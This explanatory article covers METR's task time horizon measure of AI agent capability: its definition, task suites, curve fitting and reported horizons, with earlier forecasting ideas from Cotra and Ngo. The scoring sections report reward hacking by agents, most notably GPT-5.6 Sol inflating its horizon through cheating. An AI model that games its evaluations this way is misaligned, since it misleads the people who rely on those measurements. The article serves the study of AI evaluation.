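# The task time horizon as a measure of AI agent capability

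## What a time horizon is

The task time horizon measures an AI agent's capability by how long humans take to do the tasks it can complete. An agent with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself spends on them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which reports time horizons for models going back to 2019. The paper's chart of time horizons against release dates has circulated widely since. MIT Technology Review has remarked that people often misinterpret the chart because the measures behind it are complex, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

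### The terms, on one task

One task that Kwa and colleagues used comes from a family (a group of similar tasks) named munge_data. The job is to write a Python script that converts data in JSON, a common text format for structured data, from one layout to another. Whoever takes the task has to infer the conversion rules from example files. A skilled person needs about 56 minutes.

The AI system that attempts this is an agent, meaning a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. That software is the scaffold. A model by itself only produces text; the scaffold gives it tools and manages the back-and-forth, until the agent finishes or hits a limit on time or on the amount of text. The same model can do better or worse under different scaffolds, so METR first tries it out on a small separate set of tasks, picks a scaffold and fixes spurious failures.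 It then launches six independent runs of every task in the main set, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation posts its measurements. (Kwa and colleagues made about eight.)

A program scores each run, either as a pass or fail or with a number, which METR converts to a pass or fail using a threshold meant to represent human performance. People then review runs that may contain reward hacking, where an agent gets the score by a trick instead of doing the work. Automatic scoring makes it practical to run hundreds of attempts per model, but it excludes the large amount of work whose quality a program cannot judge.

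METR wants a task to be a coherent unit that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's example of a real multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous attempts.

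The 56 minutes are the task's human time. To get such figures, METR pays skilled people, called baseliners, to attempt a task while being timed, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are new to the particular project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer rather than to someone who has worked on the code for years.

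Human time is the geometric mean of the successful baseliners' times. Suppose three people finished a task in 30, 50 and 120 minutes. Their ordinary average would be 67 minutes. The geometric mean, the cube root of the three times multiplied together, is 56, because it gives less weight to the slowest finisher. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that METR chose the geometric mean so that people who take far longer than others would not dominate the estimate.

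The calculation excludes failed attempts. On all but the shortest tasks, Kwa and colleagues collected 558 baseline attempts, of which 286 succeeded. Rein agreed that a competent person's failure is evidence that a task is hard, but thought METR would need more attempts per task to make good use of that evidence. When METR has no usable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate, as it did for 21 tasks in the original collection.

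METR fits a success curve to the human time for each task and the agent's record of passes and fails. The curve gives the agent's probability of success as a function of human time, and it falls because agents do well on short tasks and badly on long ones. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and "time horizon" without a number means this one. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 56 minutes has a 50 percent chance, according to the curve, of passing a task as long as munge_data. It may still pass munge_data every time, or never, because tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for models. The 80 percent horizon is the human time at which the same curve crosses 80 percent. It is always shorter than the 50 percent horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found that the two differ by a factor of four to six.

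### METR and its reasons

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tests advanced AI models for catastrophic risks, sometimes before their release. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes regular assessments of whether the leading AI companies, taken together, pose a significant near-term risk of losing control of their systems. Kwa and colleagues open their paper with the worry that capable AIs could develop weapons of mass destruction autonomously, or copy themselves and adapt outside human control. They add that many developers had promised to choose their safeguards based on measurements of specific capabilities. Developers need meaningful measurements to carry out such promises.

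AI capability is usually measured with benchmarks, fixed sets of problems on which a model's score is the share it solves. A new benchmark typically starts out too hard. Models improve until they solve so much of it that their scores no longer distinguish them, which is called saturation, and researchers move on to a harder one. Each benchmark therefore covers only a short stretch of history. Rein told AXRP that anyone could see that the tests of 2025 were much harder than those of 2017, but the comparison relied on impressions, and people came to it with different prior opinions. He and his colleagues wanted a vertical axis on which to plot progress over the whole period.

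METR also wanted the axis to mean something outside the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its announcement of the paper, noted that models were improving very quickly on tests, yet the best agents could not reliably do even the fairly low-skill computer work of a remote assistant. A benchmark percentage does not show that gap, but a length of time might, since most people have some idea of what a colleague can get done in an hour.

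### The task suites

A task suite is the fixed collection of tasks on which METR scores its agents. The one behind most of the figures in circulation is TH1.1, which METR released in January 2026. It holds 228 tasks from three sources:

- 66 software atomic actions (SWAA), single steps that take a person between one second and 30 seconds. One is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, and the file names give the answer away. METR wrote these so that it could place models from before 2023 on the scale at all.
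- 157 tasks from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which run from about a minute to about 30 hours and cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. This is where munge_data belongs. A shorter one, at nine minutes, asks for a bug fix in the input files of a molecular simulation.
- 5 tasks from RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench), all of them machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours. In one, somebody has scrambled the embeddings of a neural network, the lists of numbers it uses to represent its inputs, and the task is to repair them.

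Rein gave several reasons on AXRP for keeping the tasks close to programming. The dangers that most concern METR involve software, cybersecurity and AI research. Developers were focusing on the same areas, and code is much easier to grade automatically than a short story. He conceded that measuring performance where developers try hardest will overstate what agents can do elsewhere. He said methods that work in these areas may carry over to others with modest extra effort, but called that an open question.

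The original suite of March 2025, TH1.0, had 170 tasks. For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised another 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring had errors or agents could too easily cheat. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 ratings come from baseliners' times; the rest are estimates.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter when TH1.1 appeared, already describes the suite as nearly saturated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced its successor, TH2, in the November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. TH2 adds tasks estimated to take humans far longer. METR also tested models on more open-ended work, such as designing a new evaluation for METR's own researchers to judge.

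### Reported horizons

The table shows the scale. Most of its figures come from METR's own publications. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote as a METR employee. The last row rests on weaker evidence, because *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a report by the news site The Information, and "a work week" is a journalist's round number. OpenAI makes the GPT models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models.

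| Model | Date of figure | 50 percent horizon | Suite | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | March 2025 | 2 seconds | TH1.0 | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | January 2026 | about 4 minutes | TH1.1 | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | TH1.0 | METR |
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 3 h 34 min | TH1.1 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | TH1.1 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | about 12 hours | TH1.1 | Cotra |
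| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about one work week | TH2 | Faisal |

GPT-5 appears twice because the same model's horizon rose by 55 percent when METR changed the suite. GPT-4's fell by 35 or 57 percent, depending on the version. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the different tasks and to chance variation between runs, and in small part to new evaluation software. The new figures do generally fall inside the old margins of error, as METR notes, but those margins are very wide. For GPT-5 on TH1.1 the 95 percent interval runs from about two hours to eight, and for Claude Opus 4.6 Cotra reports 5.3 to 66 hours. A horizon quoted without its suite and interval can easily mislead by a factor of two.

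In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on TH1.1.

The horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and about every four months when measured only from 2023 with TH1.1. This growth rate is more reliable than any single row of the table, since a suite that is too easy or too hard shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, while counting the baseliners' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

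### Four accounts of the figure

None of this settles what the number measures, which matters to anyone who wants to apply a horizon to work outside the suite. One view is that human time is a natural unit of capability. Kwa and colleagues take this view when they present the horizon as an intuitive measure of what AI can do compared with people, and so does anyone who reads "five hours" as five hours' worth of work.

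On a rival account, the horizon is a score of the kind used in item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, which places test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on a common scale. Human time is then only a proxy for difficulty, and possibly an uneven one. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

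Others take the horizon as a sign that length itself causes failure, because a longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. METR leaned toward this view in its 2025 announcement, saying that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

Finally, some critics deny that the figure measures capability at all. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the tasks that determined the estimates at the time were mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train their models on, and only 14 tasks were in the relevant range of lengths. A company could raise its model's horizon by collecting more training material of the same kind, without making the model better at much else. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data on how AI performs at real work inside OpenAI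 and Google. The tasks it can reliably finish there are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart would suggest, and Naam concludes that the chart shows little more than performance on a benchmark.

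## Earlier ideas of horizon length in AI forecasting

Well before METR drew its chart, AI researchers were rating tasks by how long they take a person. Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave business executives a rule of thumb in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016). If a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, he wrote, AI can probably automate it now or soon. Examples included judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian and finding abusive posts online.

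The one-second limit in this rule applies to the person's time, as in METR's measure, not the machine's. The rule reflects the kind of AI that worked in 2016. Nearly all recent progress had come from supervised learning, in which a program learns from many labelled examples to turn an input into a simple response, and snap judgements have that form. Ng did not base the cut-off on measurements, and he was still repeating it to Fortune (2017) two months later. To find out whether the cut-off had changed since, someone would have had to time people on tasks and test AI systems on the same ones.

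### Effective horizon length

The word "horizon" first had a different meaning in AI forecasting. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI model, one whose impact would rival the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, used the human brain as a guide to how much computation the training would take. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, calls Cotra's report the first discussion of horizons its authors know of.

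Training a model means making many small changes to its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and keeping the changes that help. The effective horizon length is the average amount of data the model must process before one can tell, with a given level of confidence, whether a change has helped or hurt. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback one word later, while a model learning to run a company might need simulated years of experience before anyone could tell whether a change had helped.

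Cotra counts this data in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a human can process in a second, which for text is three or four words. The horizon is therefore a length of time, but it can differ from the length of the task. Noisy feedback lengthens it even if each attempt is short, and so do important cases that rarely occur. The horizon can also be much shorter than the task. Cotra guessed that a model learning to handle customer service calls would have a horizon well below the few minutes of a typical call, because much of what it must learn is to produce sensible English, and it gets feedback on that almost word by word.

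The computation needed for training is then a product:

$$\text{training computation} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here $F$ is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per subjective second, $H$ is the effective horizon length and $P$ is the number of parameters. The last term, with constants $K$ and $\alpha$, is the number of horizons' worth of data a model of that size needs.

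Cotra works through the case of a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. People need hours of play for that, so $H$ is set at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. A brain somewhere between a bee's and a mouse's might be big enough, which suggests $10^{11}$ operations per second and 3 billion parameters. With $K = 1700$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, the model needs $1700 \times (3 \times 10^9)^{0.8}$ hours of play, or about 65 billion. Multiplying by 3,600 and by $10^{11}$ gives roughly $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, at a cost of about 200 million dollars. (The printed calculation has $10^{11}$ where the parameter count belongs, but only 3 billion gives the stated result.)

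The cost is proportional to $H$. Training the same model would cost about 60,000 dollars with a horizon of one second and about 2 trillion dollars with a horizon of one year.

Cotra thought every value of $H$ from one subjective second to several years was plausible for a transformative model, and called $H$ the biggest source of uncertainty. The table shows how the report divides this range. The boundaries and weights follow a 2022 summary by the research group Epoch AI. The report gave the remaining 35 percent of the weight to other hypotheses.

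| Horizon | Range of H | Median H | Median training computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | $10^{31}$ operations | 15% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | $3 \times 10^{34}$ operations | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | $10^{38}$ operations | 20% |

The range is so wide because Cotra did not know what kind of training a transformative model would need. A lot of valuable work comes in short, repetitive chunks, and by 2020 language models were already learning to complete code from word-by-word feedback, which favours the short end. But GPT-3 had processed the equivalent of about 3,000 years of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution may have needed whole generations to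 select better learners, so training might need months or years of experience for each comparison between learners.

There may be ways around this. Human overseers can immediately reward behaviour whose benefits come later, as parents do with homework. Skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota had a horizon of only about two minutes but beat people at games of about 20 minutes, largely because it was so good at fast combat that mediocre strategy was enough.

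Any real training would mix several timescales, and the result depends heavily on the mix. Suppose the timescales run from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times the last, and the shortest gets a fixed share of the training data, the next gets the same share of what is left, and so on. The effective horizon is then 15 minutes if the share is 80 percent and 4.4 years if it is 20 percent.

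Cotra's ranges are subjective probabilities, not measurements. *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post announcing the report, describes the report's numerical estimates as "very much in flux". The report comes closest to rating a model by the length of its tasks in a footnote about GPT-3, where Cotra's impression was that the model had so far managed only tasks that would take a person less than a minute.

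Some readers have since merged the two quantities. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, credits the report with introducing "time horizons" and argues that METR's results rule out the range of seconds, because AI has already moved on to tasks that take people hours. This doesn't follow from Cotra's definition. A horizon of seconds means that useful feedback arrives every few seconds during training, whatever the trained model can do afterwards. If word-by-word training turned out to produce agents that finish hour-long tasks, that would be evidence *for* the short range. (The retrospective also argues that the horizon assumptions made little difference in the end. The forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks too late, and Astral Codex Ten mainly blames an underestimate of how fast algorithms would improve.)

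The two quantities may still be connected. If models can learn long tasks only from slow feedback, that training is expensive and models will learn to do long tasks late. AI Futures Project gives this as part of its explanation for agents' trouble with long tasks. But this is a hypothesis about training, and METR's calculation does not depend on it.

### t-AGI

METR's sense of "horizon" comes more directly from Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Ngo proposed a continuous scale instead of a single threshold. A system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t to do the task.

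A 1-second AGI would have to beat experts at quick trivia questions and at recognising objects in pictures. A 1-hour AGI would also have to sit exams, diagnose patients, give legal opinions and provide therapy. A 1-month AGI would also have to found a startup and write a new operating system. A 1-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because longer projects can almost always be split into parts. The time limit applies only to the humans, since Ngo deliberately set aside how long the AI runs and how many copies of it work at once.

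Ngo expected long tasks to be harder for AI because staying coherent over time is difficult and because training on long tasks takes more computation. The post cites Cotra's model for the second reason. In Ngo's account, effective horizon length is thus one reason t might grow slowly, but t is defined without it.

Nobody had measured t for the systems of 2023. Ngo judged that they were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. He called the value of the framework "ultimately an empirical matter". One commenter guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, or double about every five and a half months. Another expected t to grow slowly at first, then faster as AI began to speed up AI research. The first guess is fairly close to the doubling times METR later reported, but the match may be luck because t covers a much broader set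 of abilities.

The comments also make a good objection, which is that time is not the only thing that makes a task difficult. A chess grandmaster who looks at the board for one second could beat GPT-4, but only thanks to years of study, which t doesn't include. In the same discussion, a commenter compared summarising a 10,000-page book with doing original research on a new kind of laser sensor, each of which might take a month. The commenter expected AI to manage the summary soon, but thought language models might never be able to do the research. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but still expected the gaps between them to be shorter than people would otherwise think.

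t-AGI is a much more demanding standard than METR's horizon. Suppose METR tests an agent on ten one-hour programming tasks, and it passes the same five every time and fails the other five every time. Its success rate at that length is 50 percent, so its horizon is about an hour if the rest of its results fit the curve. But it is far from being a 1-hour AGI, because Ngo's definition requires it to succeed at most tasks and it fails half of these. Even passing all ten would not be enough, because a 1-hour AGI must also handle patients and legal questions, and must do better than most experts, whereas METR requires only a passing score.

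Kwa and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote, where they say they are forecasting a one-month horizon on software tasks and not a 1-month AGI. They think a system with that horizon might still be quite general, since AI's abilities in different areas have tended to be correlated. They credit Ngo with the proposal to describe AI capability by human time, and they extrapolate their trend to one month, or 167 working hours, partly because of what Ngo thought a 1-month AGI could do.

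### From definitions to timed tasks

Most of the other forecasting work that Kwa and colleagues cite uses measures other than horizon length. A 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the computation used in AI training had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012. Later researchers used computation to predict benchmark scores. Others asked experts what a score meant in practice, for example whether a model with a given result on a hacking benchmark could develop malware on its own. Kwa and colleagues also cite Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on the computing power of the human brain, from which Cotra took figures for the biological anchors.

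Human times did exist for some tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that OpenAI released in 2024, included annotators' estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that the estimates for the easiest bugs were lower than the times METR's own contractors needed.

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, originally had seven problems, including predicting the best settings for a large training run from much smaller experiments and building a language model without using division or exponentiation. METR gave people eight hours on a problem and told them to get the best score they could. For HCAST, METR instead fixes the target score and records how long people take to reach it. It also records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and pays bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than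 the others.

RE-Bench is closer to Ngo's idea than HCAST is, since it fixes the experts' time and compares the quality of the results, while HCAST fixes the quality and measures the time. To put both on one scale, Kwa and colleagues rated every RE-Bench problem at eight hours and set its passing score at the average for people who spent seven to nine hours on it. That score may be somewhat too demanding, because those people were allowed to use AI tools.

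Adding the very short SWAA tasks gave METR the single scale that Rein and his colleagues wanted. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) called the approach "novel and interesting" and described human time as a common measure for very different kinds of task.

Neither Cotra's horizon nor Ngo's t could have served as a practical measure of agent capability. Cotra's horizon describes how a model learns rather than what it can do once trained, and establishing Ngo's t would require testing a system against experts on most kinds of cognitive work. METR's horizon requires only a set of timed tasks and an agent's results on them, and it comes with a margin of error. However, the result depends on which tasks are chosen and whose times are used.

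METR's own baseliners show how much this can matter. Kwa and colleagues calculated the baseliners' horizon in the same way as the models' and got about an hour and a half. Ngo's scheme would suggest about eight hours, since its standard for t = 8 hours is an expert given eight hours, and METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider their result artificially low, because the pay scheme gave people a reason to abandon a hard task early and move on to one where they expected to earn more.

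## How the horizon is calculated

METR calculates the horizon by fitting a curve to data on how long each task takes people and how often the agent passes it. Kwa and colleagues set out the procedure in their 2025 paper, and METR still follows it apart from small changes, such as the number of runs per task. The calculation doesn't use the time the agent takes or the model's release date.

### Timing people

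The time recorded for a person's attempt usually includes more than the work itself. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baseline attempts and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Overhead like this would take far longer than a SWAA task itself, which may take two seconds. So METR's own employees did the SWAA tasks in a custom web app whose timer started after the general instructions and stopped as soon as they chose a response. They did each multiple-choice task four times and each fill-in-the-blank task three times. METR dropped five of its 71 draft tasks because more than one person failed them.

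METR chose the geometric mean to limit the influence of slow finishers. It suits the data because people's times on a task are roughly log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Someone who takes three times as long as usual is then about as common as someone who takes a third as long. The geometric mean averages the logarithms, so it estimates the median, the time that half of successful people would beat. Kwa and colleagues add that the geometric mean predicts agents' results better than the arithmetic mean does.

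The choice of mean has a moderate effect on the figures. One of the paper's main authors wrote in a METR note on the measure's limitations (2026) that arithmetic means would be about 25 percent higher. If every human time rose by 25 percent, every horizon would too, and the doubling time would stay the same. The author thought consistency mattered most.

Leaving out failed attempts is harder to justify, because if only the quickest people manage a hard task, their times make it look shorter than it is for a typical professional. Kwa and colleagues expect this bias to be worst on the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed, and to make the agents' horizons too short. However, collecting enough attempts to use the failures would be expensive, and they argue that people often failed for reasons that do not apply to an AI, such as boredom or a lack of expertise. One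 alternative is survival analysis, which would count a failed three-hour attempt as a sign that the task takes more than three hours.

Estimates for tasks without usable times can draw on similar tasks with known times, or on trial runs by people who did not work under the strict baseline conditions. In a later review of its modelling choices, METR assessed the accuracy of all these figures by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing estimates with the times that baseliners went on to record. About 80 percent of single attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and about 80 percent of the estimates fell within a factor of four. Averaging three successful attempts reduces the factor of three to slightly under two.

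### Scoring the agent

A budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, partly limits an agent's run. METR sets it high enough that it should rarely affect the results. According to METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model built for programming, each attempt had a budget of 32 million tokens, and using more than 5 million improved the results only modestly.

An agent that passes a two-hour task in four minutes gets the same credit as one that needs four hours. METR does not publish running times because they depend heavily on which company hosts the model and on the exact setup. It does note that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

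For HCAST tasks with a graded score, the threshold for a pass is the target score that METR gave the baseliners, so the agent has to meet the same standard as the people whose times set the task's length. However, a threshold ignores partial progress. In one HCAST task, the agent has to produce a version of a trading simulator that runs 30 times as fast. If the threshold is a 30-fold speed-up, an agent that achieves a 20-fold speed-up fails, just like an agent that achieves none. When Kwa and colleagues used the graded scores instead, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, rose from about one hour to nearly two. They preferred the threshold because earning half the points on a typical task is easier than matching a person in half of all attempts.

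METR's reviewers use language models and keyword searches to help find reward hacks, which are runs where the agent cheated. METR keeps these runs in the data but re-scores a run as a failure if the cheating was unambiguous and made the run look successful. Suppose an agent makes eight runs at a task, of which four pass honestly, two pass through unambiguous cheating and two fail. Its success rate is 50 percent. The rate would be 67 percent if METR deleted the two cheating runs and 75 percent if it counted them as successes.

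For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, accepting the reward hacks would have raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, well within the margin of error. The rule mattered far more for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. Its horizon was 11.3 hours under the usual rule and more than 270 hours with the cheating accepted, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Neither number is a clean measurement of ability, because accepting the cheating counts work the model did not do, and the usual rule treats every task on which it cheated as one it could not have done honestly.

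### Weighting the tasks

Tasks in the same family resemble each other. For example, the tasks in one HCAST family are to construct crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can construct a 3-by-3 puzzle has a better than average chance with a 5-by-5 one. If every task counted equally, a few large families could dominate the result.

METR gives each task in a family of $n$ tasks a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$. A task that is alone in its family has a weight of 1. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of one quarter, so the family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between treating the family as 16 separate pieces of evidence and treating it as one. The weighting particularly reduces the influence of the 66 SWAA tasks, which belong to only five families and so together count as much as at most about 18 unrelated tasks. METR found in its review that removing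 the weights changes the horizons by less than 10 percent.

### The success curve

METR assumes that an agent's chance of passing a task depends on the task's human time in the following way:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

- $p$ is the probability that the agent passes the task.
- $t$ is the task's human time.
- $h$ is the agent's 50 percent horizon, in the same units as $t$.
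- $\beta$ is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

METR knows $t$ and the agent's results, and has to find $h$ and $\beta$. (Item response theory would estimate the difficulty of each task from the results as well; here $\log t$ takes its place.)

When $t$ equals $h$, the two logarithms cancel. Then $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, so $h$ is the 50 percent horizon. To get the horizon for any other success rate, it helps to rewrite the formula. With natural logarithms, $e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}$ is the same as $(t/h)^{\beta}$, so

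$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Turning both sides upside down and subtracting 1 gives $(t/h)^{\beta} = 1/p - 1$. Raising both sides to the power $1/\beta$ and multiplying by $h$ gives the task length at which the agent's success rate is $p$:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The 80 percent horizon is $h \cdot (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, where $h$ is the 50 percent horizon, $\beta$ is the slope, and $1/4$ comes from $1/0.8 - 1$. With a slope of 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 percent horizon was four to six times as long as the 80 percent horizon, which corresponds to slopes between 1 and about 0.77.

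Suppose an agent passes a 30-minute task in 75 percent of its runs and an eight-hour task in 25 percent. Exactly one curve goes through both points, and it has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.79. The agent has not tried a two-hour task, and no task needs to have that length, because the horizon is a point on the fitted curve. An agent can also pass tasks longer than its horizon. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a horizon of 110 minutes on TH1.0 and passed several tasks of more than four hours. The horizon is therefore not the length of the longest task an agent can complete, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it that way in one place.

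Now add a two-hour task that the agent passes every time. No curve of this shape fits all three results, so METR needs a rule for choosing the best compromise. It picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{\text{tasks}} w\,\big[\,S \ln p + (1 - S)\ln(1 - p)\,\big]$$

Here $w$ is the task's weight, $S$ is the share of runs that the agent passed and $p$ is the probability of a pass according to the curve. The sum is larger when the observed results have a high probability under the curve, and choosing the curve with the largest sum is called maximum likelihood estimation. In the example, the best curve predicts pass rates of 90 percent at 30 minutes, 71 percent at two hours and 40 percent at eight hours, where the real rates were 75, 100 and 25 percent. The extra task has more than doubled the horizon, to about five hours, although METR's real suites have enough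 tasks that a single one matters much less.

The rule heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out to be wrong. When the agent fails every run of a task, the sum loses about 0.7 if the curve predicted a 50 percent chance of success, and 6.9 if it predicted 99.9 percent. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve, which is one reason METR has also tried other curves.

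With only two numbers to adjust, METR cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so an agent's 80 percent horizon can fall when the agent improves on long tasks. Suppose an improved version of the made-up agent, tested on the original two tasks, passes the eight-hour task half the time but does no better on the 30-minute one. Its 50 percent horizon rises from two hours to eight. Its 80 percent horizon falls from 21 minutes to about 15, even though it has not become worse at either task, because the curve through the new points is flatter. In the note on limitations, METR's author acknowledges this effect and says a more flexible curve would be better. The author explains that the 80 percent horizon was something of an afterthought, that METR wanted a method people could easily understand, and that it had too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters.

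METR fits a separate curve to each agent's results. Each curve has its own slope, though METR could have used a shared one. Because the fits are separate, testing a new model on the same suite does not change the older horizons. METR uses release dates only afterwards, when it plots the horizons against them to estimate the doubling time. If GPT-5 had come out a year earlier with the same results, the trend would be different but GPT-5's horizon would be the same.

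### A worked example: GPT-5

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives both of GPT-5's horizons on TH1.0: 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) at 50 percent and 26 minutes at 80 percent. These two figures are enough to recover the whole curve. The 80 percent formula says that $26 = 137 \cdot (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. Taking logarithms and solving for the slope gives

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(137/26)} = \frac{1.386}{1.662} \approx 0.83$$

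Because METR rounds its horizons to the minute, the slope could be anywhere from 0.82 to 0.85. (The figures also predate a correction of March 2026, when METR removed a term that had made all the curves slightly too flat.)

With $h = 137$ minutes and $\beta = 0.83$, the formula gives a 78 percent chance of success on a 30-minute task. Here $t/h$ is 0.219, which gives 0.28 when raised to the power 0.83, and $1/(1 + 0.28)$ is 0.78. The table applies the same steps to other task lengths. All the named tasks appear in Kwa and colleagues' paper.

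| Human time | Example | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | pick out the shell script | 99.9% |
| 9 minutes | fix the input files of a molecular simulation | 91% |
| 30 minutes | – | 78% |
| 56 minutes | munge_data | 68% |
| 2 h 17 min | – | 50% |
| 8 hours | speed up the trading simulator | 26% |
| 30 hours | the longest HCAST tasks | 10% |

The chance of passing declines gradually as tasks get longer. According to the formula, the odds of passing, which are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, equal $(h/t)^{\beta}$. Each time the task length doubles, GPT-5's odds fall by about 44 percent, whether the task goes from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. So GPT-5 can have a 137-minute horizon and still fail almost a third of the time on tasks of less than an hour, while passing a quarter of the tasks that take a full working day.

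The formula can also produce horizons that the data cannot support. For a success rate of 99 percent, it gives GPT-5 a horizon of 33 seconds, but METR does not publish 99 percent horizons. TH1.0 has 170 tasks in total, and an author's note from METR estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1 percent broken or mislabelled.

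### The confidence interval

METR's announcement of TH1.1 (METR, 2026) gives GPT-5 a 95 percent interval of 68 to 281 minutes on TH1.0, from about half the estimate to about twice it. Published versions of the estimate, such as the 2 hours 15 minutes in OpenAI's system card (the safety document released with the model), differ by much less than that.

The 95 percent interval comes from a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on chance by recalculating it from random samples of the same data. METR's bootstrap has three levels. A program draws task families at random from the suite, putting each one back after drawing it, so some families appear two or three times and more than a third do not appear at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family, and runs within each chosen task, in the same way. Finally, it recalculates the weights and fits a new curve. Kwa and colleagues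 repeated this 10,000 times. The interval excludes the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of the resulting horizons.

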